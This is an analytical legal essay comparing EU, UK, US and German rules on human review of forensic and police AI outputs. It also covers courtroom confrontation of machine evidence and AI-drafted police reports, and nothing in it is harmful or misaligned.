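Remote biometric identification has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorized people have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's logs must record who these people were, the database searched, the times of use and the input that led to a match. "Separately" presumably rules out a second signature from someone who never looked at the images. It is less clear whether the second person may know the first one's answer, but a laboratory that wants two independent opinions should hide it.

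The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police make many of the searches for which a false match would be most serious, so this exception may remove the rule's protection where people most need it. The exception removes only the separate verification by two people. Police would still need a competent person to oversee the system, but Article 14 would not expressly require that person to confirm each match.

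Article 26(10) adds rules for searches made after the event, such as those using recorded footage. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. An arrest based on a face match alone would therefore be unlawful. Unlike Article 11, the ban does not cover decisions that significantly affect a person but have no adverse legal effect. Police must document each use in the case file and submit annual reports on their use of these systems.

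When police search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must also ask for permission, within 48 hours at the latest, from a judge or an authority whose decision is binding and open to court review. They don't need permission for the initial identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts linked to the offense. They would therefore need permission to look for a known suspect in a station's recordings, but not to identify the stranger in the shop camera's image. The rule makes sense as a limit on tracking people, but it does little to catch a mistaken identity, because the first search is the most likely to produce a lookalike.

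The logs may be deleted before the defense needs them. A police force must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and a serious case can take far longer to reach trial. The case file should outlast the logs, but the Act does not list what the police must record in it. A drafter can fix this by requiring the force to copy the log entries into the file.

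### When the AI Act's rules start

These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

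A system already in use on the starting date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A police force that installs a face-search program in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the oversight rules apply. The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and include a ban on adverse legal decisions based solely on *live* remote identification. As of December 2026, Article 11 is still the general EU rule for searches of recorded images.

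### The United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British rules for automated decisions by police, which are in Part 3 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018). The new sections came fully into force on 5 February 2026. They use the same test of meaningful human involvement as the EU guidance. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling.

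ICO guidance explains that, before the change, police could not make significant decisions solely by automated means unless a law required or authorized them. That restriction now applies only to decisions that involve sensitive data, which are also allowed if the person explicitly consents. Most of a laboratory's biometric systems use sensitive data, so the stricter rule still covers them. It may not cover a program that uses phone records to place a suspect at the scene.

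Police may fully automate other significant decisions if they inform the person, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the decision. These safeguards do not apply when, for example, they would prejudice an investigation, provided that someone reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable and is meaningfully involved in doing so. The suspect might never learn of this reconsideration, which leaves its quality entirely to the police.

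The Act does not require the person to be trained or competent. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London public-sector technology body LOTI, goes further and recommends that human review be timely, meaningful and competent. A police force can adopt that standard voluntarily. Ministers can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. Those regulations could require expertise or allow a quick look to be enough.

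The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 addresses competence in England and Wales through a statutory code, which took effect in October 2023. For the forensic activities it covers, the code requires laboratories and police units to validate their methods, including software, and to show that their practitioners are competent. The regulator can investigate a unit that puts a case at risk and order it to stop the work until it fixes the problem. A breach does not by itself make anyone liable, but a criminal court can take it into account when considering the evidence. The code is therefore more useful to the suspect in the pistol case than the data protection rules are, since it requires the analyst to know how to use the DNA program, not just to be there.

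### The United States

No general American statute requires a person to review forensic software. States and cities have instead used two methods to restrict what police may do with a face match.

Washington State's 2020 law on government face recognition requires meaningful human review of decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The reviewer must have authority to alter the decision and be trained in what the program can and cannot do and how to interpret its output. A match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause, the level of evidence American police need for an arrest. Agencies must tell criminal defendants before trial if they used face recognition on them.

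Other rules require further evidence but not human review. Maryland's 2024 law bars police from relying on a face match alone for probable cause or a positive identification. Virginia went further in 2022 by barring police from using matches in the sworn statements they submit to obtain a warrant, although a defendant can still use a match as evidence of innocence. A Virginia operator who breaks the agency's face-recognition policy commits a misdemeanor.

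The value of requiring additional evidence depends on the quality of that evidence. In 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a face search produced his old driver's license photograph. A security contractor, who had seen only the shop's video, had then picked him from a set of photographs. Because the search had selected a man who resembled the thief, someone comparing him with the video was likely to choose him too. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed not to arrest people based solely on a face search, or on a photo lineup that follows directly from one. The second restriction is more useful because a detective could satisfy the first with a lineup that repeated the program's mistake.

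A White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, issued in April 2025, binds federal agencies, including the FBI's laboratory, but not county laboratories. It treats AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. This test covers more than "solely automated" decisions, because an output can be a principal basis even when a detective also looked at it. Agencies must test high-impact systems, train their operators, and provide human oversight and a way to intervene. They must stop using a noncompliant system unless they obtain a waiver.

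Representative Mark Takano introduced versions of the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act in Congress in 2019, 2021 and 2024, but none became law. The bill would have created federal testing standards for forensic software and stopped companies from using trade secrets to withhold it from the defense. Like Andrea Roth's first principles, it relied on testing and access, and it would not have required a human to review each result.

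### Laboratory standards

Standards bodies have filled some of these gaps. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to have results reviewed and authorized before it releases them. The laboratory must give this task to competent people it has authorized to do it, and the report must identify the person who authorized the report. A 2009 EU decision requires accreditation to this standard for laboratories that produce DNA profiles or fingerprint data for the police. If the invented laboratory were in the EU and the decision covered it, it would already need a competent person to authorize its 500 matches, a year before the AI Act's oversight rules begin.

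The standard lets the laboratory decide how thorough that review is. An authorizer might repeat each comparison or only check that the forms are complete, and either could count as review.

DNA laboratories have more specific duties. The 2015 American guidelines on probabilistic genotyping from SWGDAM, a working group of DNA scientists, describe the software as a tool to assist the analyst, not a replacement for human evaluation of the DNA data or human interpretation before a report. The FBI's quality standards also require a second qualified analyst to do a technical review of casework, and the laboratory must have a procedure for handling disagreements between the analyst and reviewer over conclusions. This procedure gives the reviewer's objection some effect, though it need not let the reviewer make the final decision.

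The same FBI standards allow automation where the task is easier. For database profiles from known people, a laboratory may use a validated "expert system" that interprets a single person's DNA without human intervention and flags samples that fail its quality rules. The need for human review depends on how difficult the sample is to interpret and how easy it is to take another one.

American police use a federal database called NIBIN to compare bullets and cartridge cases. A possible match from its software is only a "lead" until a firearms examiner compares the items under a microscope and confirms a "hit". Police can act on a lead before it is confirmed, so the distinction protects a suspect only if detectives understand it.

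### Comparing the rules

The table sets out the main duties. "None stated" means that the provision itself is silent, though other law may supply the missing duty.

| Rule | Trigger | Person required | Qualifications | Power to override | Record kept | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Solely automated police decision with serious effects | Someone who intervenes, where the law permits the decision | None stated | None stated | None stated | Set by national law |
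| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2), from December 2027 | Use of a high-risk system | Assigned overseer | Competence, training and authority | Yes | System logs | Fines |
| AI Act, Article 14(5), from December 2027 | Action on a remote biometric identification | Two people, unless the police exception applies | Competence, training and authority | Both must confirm | Logs that identify both | Fines |
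| AI Act, Article 26(10), from December 2027 | Police search of recorded biometric data | An authority to approve some searches | None stated for a reviewer | The authority can refuse the search | Case file and annual report | Fines |
| UK *Data Protection Act 2018*, sections 50A–50D | Significant police decision | Someone meaningfully involved, or safeguards where the law permits automation | None stated | Implied by "meaningful" | None stated | Action by the ICO |
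| Forensic Science Regulator's code | Forensic activity the code covers | Practitioner | Demonstrated competence | Set by the unit's procedures | Validation and competence records | Order to stop work; effect on the evidence in court |
| Washington State law | Face-recognition decision with serious effects | Reviewer | Training | Yes | Records for audit | None stated for poor review |
| Virginia law | Use of a face match to obtain a warrant | None; police need other evidence | Training for operators | Does not arise | Records for audit and disclosure | Misdemeanor for breaking agency policy |
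| Detroit settlement | Arrest or lineup after a face search | None; police need other evidence | Training for police | Does not arise | Audit of past cases | Court enforcement |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | Federal AI that is a principal basis for a serious decision | Overseer | Training | Ability to intervene | Impact assessment | Agency must stop using the system |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Release of a laboratory result | Authorizer | Competence | Can withhold authorization | Name on the report | Loss of accreditation |
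| FBI DNA standards | DNA casework report | Second analyst | Qualified in the method | Disagreement procedure | Documented review | Loss of access to the national database |

The maximum fine for breaching Article 14 of the AI Act is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Agent Liability EU, a compliance website. That may worry a vendor, but a police laboratory may not face the same fine, because each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined.

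Article 11 and the British data protection rules require only that a person be involved, though in Britain that involvement must be meaningful. The AI Act's oversight rules, the Forensic Science Regulator's code, ISO/IEC 17025 and the FBI standards also require the person to be competent. Washington's law and the federal memorandum fall between these groups because they require training, which an agency can provide without checking whether anyone learned from it. An officer might complete a course on a face-search program and still be poor at telling two strangers apart.

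Even the stricter texts rarely define competence for a particular task. A drafter can define it by naming the test a reviewer must pass, such as comparing face pairs or DNA mixtures for which the laboratory knows the answers, and by setting how often the reviewer must retake it.

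## Providing a witness for machine evidence in court

A court can exclude a laboratory's DNA result at trial because the wrong person came to present it, even if the laboratory followed every applicable review standard. In the United States, the Sixth Amendment gives the accused the right to confront "the witnesses against" them. Courts have spent more than twenty years working out when the author of a laboratory report is one of those witnesses, and they have only begun to consider reports with no human author.

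### How the analyst became a required witness

Before 2004, an American prosecutor could often use an absent person's statement if the judge found it reliable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Crawford v. Washington*. Michael Crawford had stabbed a man and claimed self-defense. His wife could not testify without his consent, so prosecutors played the jury her recorded police interview, which cast doubt on his account. The Court held that prosecutors may use a "testimonial" statement from an absent witness only if the witness is unavailable and the accused has already had a chance to cross-examine them.

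The Court did not fully define "testimonial." Coleman (2026), in *Human Confrontation*, takes it to cover statements that people make or understand as evidence for a trial, especially solemn statements to state officials. A police laboratory's report for a prosecutor fits this description well. Under *Crawford*, reliability is also no substitute for confrontation. If a DNA program's output is testimonial, its maker cannot avoid confrontation by showing that the program is almost never wrong.

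*Melendez-Diaz*, the 2009 cocaine case, applied the rule to laboratories. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the chemists who had sworn to the certificates were witnesses, so the prosecution had to bring them to court. The majority rejected Massachusetts's argument that neutral scientific tests differ from accusations, because an analyst can be incompetent or dishonest and cross-examination may expose either. It did not require everyone who had handled the sample or serviced the instrument to appear. It also accepted laws that require the accused to ask for the analyst before trial or lose the right to cross-examine them.

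Prosecutors next tried having a colleague testify in the analyst's place. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), a drunk-driving case, the analyst who had tested the blood was on unpaid leave, and another analyst from the same laboratory testified. New Mexico's highest court allowed this because it saw the absent analyst as a "mere scrivener" who copied down the machine's result. The US Supreme Court disagreed because the analyst had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal unbroken, that its number matched the report's, and that he had followed the procedure. His colleague had not watched the test and could not explain why the laboratory had put him on leave.

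In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the analyst who tested the drugs had left the laboratory, so a substitute expert read her notes and gave what Arizona called an independent opinion. The Supreme Court held that when an expert's opinion depends on an absent analyst's statements being true, the jury receives those statements as evidence of their truth. It left the Arizona courts to decide whether the notes were testimonial.

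Lower courts now disagree about how far *Smith* goes. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, heard the results of a survey of these courts' decisions. The survey found that most courts think *Smith* bars an expert from relying on an absent analyst's testimonial report at all, while others think it bars only telling the jury what the report says. The stricter reading would limit Rule 703, which lets experts base opinions on inadmissible material. A laboratory whose analyst has left is therefore safer if a current analyst interprets the instrument's data from scratch. For the DNA on the pistol, that means deciding again which peaks are real and how many people contributed, then rerunning the program.

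### The opening for machine output

That advice assumes that an instrument's data are not themselves testimony. *Bullcoming* did not decide that question. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, whose vote the majority needed, pointed out in a separate opinion that New Mexico had not offered machine-generated results alone, such as a printout from the gas chromatograph that measured the alcohol.

Some courts had already admitted such results. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a federal appeals court let a laboratory director testify that a driver's blood contained alcohol and the drug PCP, although others had run the tests. The court regarded the data as statements of the machines, which could not be witnesses in the constitutional sense.

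*Machine Testimony* (Roth, 2017) describes a border case in which a similar argument succeeded against a hearsay objection. Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado said that American officers had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. An officer had entered GPS coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a labeled digital tack on the American side. The appeals court conceded that the tack would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it by hand. Because the program had placed it, the court treated the tack much like a physical object, and a judge could check its accuracy under the rules on authentication.

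Under these rulings, the confrontation right weakens as a laboratory automates. The prosecution has to produce an analyst who types "the DNA supports inclusion", but it may not have to produce anyone if a program prints the same words. Most laboratories still depend on some human statements, because a chromatograph's printout does not show whose blood was in the tube. A laboratory with robots and barcode scanners could replace many of those statements.

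### Who testified about TrueAllele, and who saw its code

*People v. Wakefield* (2022) reached New York's highest court after a jury convicted John Wakefield of murdering a man in Schenectady, who had been strangled with a guitar amplifier cord. The prosecution sent the DNA data to Cybergenetics, whose program, TrueAllele, calculated that the DNA mixture on the cord was about 5.88 billion times more probable if Wakefield had contributed to it than if an unrelated person had. Mark Perlin, who founded the company and created the program, testified at the hearing on its reliability and again at trial.

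Wakefield wanted the source code, arguing that the program was his accuser and that questioning Perlin was no substitute for examining it. An intermediate court agreed in 2019 that the report was testimonial and that people and software had produced it together. It decided that the witness in this case was Perlin, who had testified, but it did not rule out that an AI system might one day be a witness in its own right. The highest court upheld the conviction and found no confrontation violation. Judge Jenny Rivera agreed only with the result. She thought the trial court should not have admitted the TrueAllele evidence unless the defense had access to the code, but that the error had made no difference.

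A New Jersey appeals court had taken a different view of the same program a year earlier, in *State v. Pickett* (2021). TrueAllele had linked Corey Pickett to items that police recovered after a fatal shooting in Jersey City, and Perlin again testified at a hearing on reliability. Cybergenetics offered to let the defense expert read the code on a screen and take handwritten notes, but the expert would owe $1 million for any improper copying or disclosure. The program had about 170,000 lines, which would have taken eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour.

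The court ordered the prosecution to provide the code and related development records under a protective order limiting who could see them. It reasoned that outsiders might need the code to check whether the program matched its published descriptions. A defense expert's review of another DNA program, New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool, had revealed a function that its makers had not disclosed.

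The two decisions are compatible, because *Pickett* concerned what the defense needed before a judge ruled on reliability and *Wakefield* concerned whom the accused could confront at trial. Laboratories would find *Wakefield* harder to copy, because its witness, Perlin, had invented the program. Most laboratories run software that someone else wrote and send their own analyst to court, who can defend the number of contributors but not the code. Perlin knew the code but also owned a company that stood to gain if courts accepted it. Cross-examination can bring out that interest, but it would not reveal a coding error that Perlin had not noticed.

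### Three proposals for a fully automated report

Suppose the laboratory in the pistol case automates every step. Robots extract the DNA, a program determines that three people contributed and calculates a likelihood ratio of 10,000, and a language model writes the report. Nobody has looked at the sample or the result. If courts extend the reasoning about raw data to this report, the prosecutor may be able to show it to the jury without calling anyone to testify. Three American legal scholars propose different ways to prevent that or make it fairer.

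Roth would treat the program as a source whose credibility the jury has to assess. Lawyers have long worried that human witnesses may be insincere, ambiguous, forgetful or mistaken about what they perceived. Machines have comparable weaknesses, which she calls black box dangers. A program may give a false result because its programmers, or its own learning from data, made it favor the wrong answer. Its output may be imprecise or ambiguous, as when a report says that DNA "supports inclusion" without naming the alternative. The program may also analyze the evidence wrongly, for example by counting three contributors when there were four.

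Roth proposes the kinds of testing and pretrial access that she later built into her four principles. Judges could also instruct juries about a program's weaknesses or require other evidence to support its result. She doesn't want a general ban on risky machine evidence. The hearsay rule for absent human speakers relies on an oath and cross-examination, neither of which suits a program, and human frailty was a large part of the reason for using machines. Her version of the confrontation right is a right to meaningfully impeach the machine (attack its credibility).

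For the automated report, this means the suspect's expert could run the program with four contributors and show the jury that the ratio falls from 10,000 to 40. The expert might also run the same data through a competing program. Whether a human has to testify for the prosecution would depend on whether the jurors could judge the result without one. Roth warns that an expert who merely repeats a machine's output can create "a veneer of scrutiny" while the machine goes unexamined. Her approach is close to the wider pretrial access that Cheng and Nunn favor, and it has the same practical weakness, because a suspect with no money for an expert cannot do much with 170,000 lines of code.

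Coleman argues that access to the machine can never be enough. Even if programs became perfectly reliable, the accused would still have an interest in meeting, face to face, a human accuser who acknowledges them and lets them take part in their own defense. This argument from dignity overlaps with the philosophical argument that somebody must answer for a statement.

He would first classify the automated report as testimonial, because the state used the system to replace analysts whose reports would have triggered the defendant's right to confront witnesses. To use the report as evidence, the prosecution would then have to produce a "proximate witness", a person connected closely enough to the system to testify on its behalf. Courts would choose this witness based on involvement, knowledge, representativeness and responsibility.

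In the automated laboratory, those principles could favor different witnesses. The technician who loads the robots is involved in the process, the developer knows the model, and the director is responsible for the laboratory and can represent it. Coleman would allow more than one witness. He also suggests that a court might exclude such a report unless the laboratory had included a person in the process to review it. Laboratories would then have a reason to design their systems with a future witness in mind, which he calls "confrontation by design".

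A court might accept a polite and responsible witness who knows very little. That witness could acknowledge the suspect, and perhaps satisfy the argument from dignity, without being able to say why the program chose three contributors. Knowledge is one of the four principles, but the list is open-ended, and a court could give another principle more weight. Coleman mentions a stronger version that would require both a person and the machine. It would cost more, but it handles this problem better than his main proposal.

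The third proposal, from Vanderbilt University law professor Jeffrey Bellin, would address a different gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Bellin thinks existing rules work well enough when an expert uses AI, because the expert has to show that the tool is reliable. His concern is with other witnesses, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). No federal rule squarely stops a police officer from telling the jury that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator, although the hearsay rule would generally keep out the same statement if another person had made it to the officer.

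The automated DNA report would then be inadmissible unless an exception applied. The business records exception would probably not help, because the laboratory prepared the report for a prosecution. The public records exception excludes law enforcement findings that prosecutors offer against a defendant. The prosecutor could try the residual exception, which requires notice and a judge's finding that the statement is trustworthy. Calling an expert who could defend the result would usually be easier.

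| Proposal | What the prosecution must do | How the suspect can attack the assumption of three contributors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the machine | Give access to the program and its records | Rerun the program with four | Useless to a suspect who has no expert |
| Require a person | Produce someone closely connected to the system | Question the witness about it | The witness may not know the answer |
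| Treat the output as hearsay | Find an exception or call an expert | Oppose the exception or question the expert | Gives no new access to the program |

Bellin's proposal would be the simplest to write into the evidence rules, since judges already know how hearsay works. Roth had rejected that approach in 2017, partly because the hearsay rule excludes much relevant evidence and has many exceptions based on tradition rather than research. A new definition in those rules would also not change what "witness" means in the Constitution.

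The proposals conflict less than their titles suggest, because a court could exclude the report when a police officer offers it, admit it through someone who knows the laboratory's process, and give the defense the program. If a legislature will pay for only one proposal, giving the defense the program and a funded expert seems the best choice for this report, because rerunning the program is the most direct way to expose a wrong count of contributors. But nobody would then have to explain the accusation to the suspect.

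### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

Federal rulemakers instead chose to apply the standards for expert testimony to machines. In November 2024, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules agreed to draft a rule on machine-generated evidence, such as a program's conclusions about DNA samples, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024).

The committee worried that prosecutors could avoid Rule 702, which governs expert testimony. An expert who relies on software has to satisfy that rule, but a prosecutor might instead call an officer who "pressed the button" on a face search and does not know how it works. Or the prosecutor might submit a written certificate under Rule 902(13), which can show that a printout came from a certain system but not that the system's result was correct.

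In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for comment. PYMNTS reports that the vote was eight to one and that the chair, Judge Jesse Furman, warned against assuming that a published rule is on its way to final approval. The proposed rule covered machine-generated evidence that a party offered without an expert and that would have fallen under Rule 702 if a witness had given it. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements: it had to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. Output from simple scientific instruments was exempt.

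The Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative future need, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Other critics feared that by describing how a party could have AI evidence admitted without an expert, the rule might encourage lawyers to leave the expert out. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) praised the rule's goals but argued that its wording would probably encourage unreliable evidence.

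Andrea Roth replied in a letter to the committee that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She was right about the law, because adding a requirement cannot make evidence easier to admit. But the critics were predicting how lawyers and judges would behave. A lawyer who had never thought of offering AI evidence without an expert might try it once a rule set out the steps, and a judge might be more comfortable allowing it.

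People also disagreed about whether the problem existed yet. A witness at a January 2026 hearing reported finding no case in which a party offered a generative AI program's conclusions without an expert (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts could be correct, because the witness's finding covered only generative AI, and face-search software is AI that need not be generative.

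#### The May 2026 redraft

After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the committee produced a new draft in May 2026. It kept the four requirements and added that the party offering the evidence must "ordinarily" provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate. The other side would have to receive reasonable notice.

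The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules also drafted an explanatory note on what judges should examine. For the automated DNA report, a judge would ask whether anyone had validated the program on mixtures like the one from the pistol, whether independent evaluators had tested it, and whether the defense had access to it. The judge would also ask what records the system kept and whether anyone could reproduce the result. If nobody could explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. An expert could overcome this problem by describing how the developers trained the system and proving that its error rate is low.

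Under the redraft, the expert has to satisfy the judge before trial, but according to the note, the party could then put the output before the jury with no expert. The note calls the inability to cross-examine "a concern" and suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume that a machine is reliable. Drafters who want the jury to see the expert questioned would have to write that into the rule. In a criminal case, the accused might still be able to insist on a witness under the Confrontation Clause, but only if the court treats the output as testimonial.

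The new draft may also no longer cover the kind of evidence that helped to prompt it. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" too broad, so the redraft covers "artificial intelligence", meaning a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A likelihood ratio is not clearly any of these, and GAO distinguishes probabilistic genotyping from AI. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the rule does not cover TrueAllele. Law360 reports that Roth had suggested "computer-generated conclusions", which would cover a DNA program more clearly.

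#### The October 2026 meeting

The committee decided on 7 May not to publish the redraft. It wanted technology experts to examine the text first and to help decide whether the country needed a rule at all. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, reports that the committee was also reviewing a survey of nearly 1,000 judges about AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years.

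The next meeting was set for 15 October 2026 in Boston, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, LCJ, a group that works on civil litigation rules, asked the committee to discuss the gap in the redraft and asked whether anyone could meaningfully test AI evidence at trial without a sponsoring expert to cross-examine.

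The outcome of the meeting is unclear. Law360's undated *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, which is short of a decision to abandon it. The meeting could not have brought Rule 707 into force, because the committee had already agreed that the redraft needed another round of public comment. As of December 2026, federal judges must still apply the older rules to AI evidence.

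### Germany's court experts

In an American trial, each side chooses its own experts and challenges the other side's. German criminal courts have a duty to establish the facts themselves, and the judge normally selects the expert, who is supposed to assist the court rather than either side. The court could ask an expert to explain the DNA result from the pistol and then question the expert directly. The suspect and defense counsel could ask questions too.

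The German code of criminal procedure does not always require the analyst to attend. Live testimony generally takes precedence over written statements, but courts may read out reports from public authorities, including state police laboratories, and certain routine reports, including blood-alcohol results. The court must call the author if it cannot establish the truth otherwise. Whether the analyst testifies therefore depends mainly on what the judges think they need to know, whereas an American defendant can demand that the author of a testimonial report appear even if the judge has no doubts.

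German trial judges have to explain their verdicts in writing, so appeals courts can check their reasoning. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice held that for an ordinary DNA comparison, the judgment need only give the statistical result. For mixtures, trial courts generally have to explain more about how the expert reached the result. American juries give no reasons, so nobody can tell whether they understood a likelihood ratio.

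Germany's main disputes about access to machine evidence have concerned speeding. Courts treat an officially approved speed camera as a standardized method, so they do not examine each reading in depth unless the driver shows a specific reason to doubt it, which is hard to do without the camera's data. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held that fair procedure can entitle drivers to see relevant measurement data that the authorities hold outside the case file. In 2023 it turned away complaints from drivers whose cameras had not stored the raw data.

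A court expert has less reason than a company's founder to defend a particular program, but being neutral does not help the expert find faults in software they cannot inspect. If the expert trusts TrueAllele's published tests and the judges trust the expert, there may be nobody in the courtroom with a strong reason to look further. The suspect can propose another expert, but the court can often refuse if it considers the question settled.

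### England and the Horizon convictions

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors in England once had to prove that the computer that produced a record had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record's accuracy, before a court could admit it. The requirement was easy to meet. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords held that a store detective familiar with the shop's tills could give this evidence without being a computer expert.

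The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing the rule in 1997. It considered the requirement burdensome and ineffective, and relied on the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the repeal took effect in April 2000. Courts then applied a common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. A defendant with such evidence can make the prosecution prove that the computer was reliable, but the records that would provide this evidence usually belong to someone else.

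At about the same time, the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system now run by Fujitsu, in its branches. The system sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them itself for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

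Human witnesses vouched for Horizon, although these convictions are sometimes described as the result of trusting a computer without a witness. At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, the Fujitsu engineer Gareth Jenkins gave expert evidence for the prosecution. Misra had blamed the system for a shortfall of about £74,000, and her lawyers had repeatedly asked for records of its faults. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. In 2013 a lawyer advising the Post Office concluded that Jenkins had known about bugs and not disclosed them in his evidence. Jenkins later told the public inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him.

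Fujitsu's staff also signed standard statements that the computer had been working properly, in words taken from the repealed section 69. They still did so in the civil case that exposed Horizon's faults. Mr Justice Fraser, who decided that case in 2019, criticized one employee for denying that the statements followed a company line. He found that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", and that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts remotely.

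Keeping section 69 might have made prosecutors and courts think harder about Horizon, but it alone would probably not have prevented the convictions, because people were willing to sign the required assurance. The defendants lacked Fujitsu's record of known errors. With that record, Misra's expert could have looked for faults like the one she suspected, and her lawyer could have asked Jenkins about each of them. The case strongly supports Roth's warning about a veneer of scrutiny, but it is weaker evidence against requiring a human witness, because Jenkins's failure to mention the bugs helped to discredit the prosecutions later.

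A witness requirement can guard against a repeat by obliging the witness to search the fault records before testifying, list any known fault that could have affected the result, and disclose their employer. The defense should receive the same records early enough for its own expert to read them. For the DNA on the pistol, the analyst would have to obtain the developer's list of known bugs for the software version the laboratory used.

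The Court of Appeal overturned 39 of the convictions in April 2021, holding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. In May 2024 Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute, an unusual step. Neither the ruling nor the statute changed the presumption that computers work properly.

Lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall had sent the Ministry of Justice a proposal for changing the presumption that computers are reliable. A party relying on a computer would first disclose its known-error records, security standards, audits and record of software changes. If these were missing or revealed a serious problem, that party would have to prove that the system was reliable. In most cases the court would not need to hold a trial about the software, and defendants would get the records that Misra's lawyers could not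 obtain.

The ministry asked for evidence on reform in January 2025. It wanted to know whether the presumption was still suitable and how a new rule could deal with complex software without making prosecutors prove the reliability of every text message or digital photograph. The presumption was still in place when the consultation closed in April 2025.

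## Signing reports drafted by software

The Fujitsu employees who vouched for Horizon signed standard wording, and some police officers now sign whole narratives that a program has drafted from their body-camera recordings. A defense lawyer can question an officer about such a report. The officer can defend it properly only by knowing where each sentence came from, and a signature doesn't show that.

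### How Draft One produces a report

Draft One is a report-writing program from Axon, which supplies body cameras to American police. *SB 524* (2025), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes how officers use it and a competitor, Truleo. The officer uploads a recording and selects the type of incident, such as a traffic violation. The program drafts a narrative from the audio and leaves brackets where the officer should add details. The officer fills these in, edits anything else that seems wrong, and signs to confirm that the report is accurate before it goes into the department's records.

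In the version the committee described, the program could not use the camera's video, so an officer who wanted a detail in the draft had to say it aloud. An officer chasing the man with the pistol might shout, "He's dropping something," and ten minutes later the camera might record a colleague saying, "Got the pistol." The program might combine the two and write, "I saw the suspect drop a pistol," which may well be true but is not what the officer said.

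An Oklahoma City detective defended AI drafts by saying that everything in them "was heard". The committee replied that these programs both transcribe speech and infer likely text. In its example from medicine, a program described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) describes a draft report from Heber City, Utah, in which an officer turned into a frog, after *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing on a television during the police call. An officer is much more likely to notice an absurd error like this one than a plausible error such as the pistol.

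Departments usually keep the recording and the signed report, but they may not keep the first draft. The digital-rights group EFF accuses the software's makers of deliberately obscuring which parts the AI wrote. California's public defenders told legislators that Draft One, one such drafting program, could already do everything the state's bill required once a department changed its settings. The bill's author listed fewer existing features, including labels, audit trails and saved recordings but not saved drafts.

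### What California and Utah require

California passed SB 524, now *Penal Code section 13663*, in 2025. The Utah Legislature had passed *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) a few months earlier.

| Subject | California, from January 2026 | Utah, from May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Records covered | Police reports that AI drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation | Police reports and other law enforcement records made with generative AI |
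| Disclosure | The name of every AI program used and a set sentence, on each page or in the text | A disclaimer that the record contains AI-generated content |
| Signature | The preparer reviewed the contents, and the facts are true and correct | The author read and reviewed the record for accuracy |
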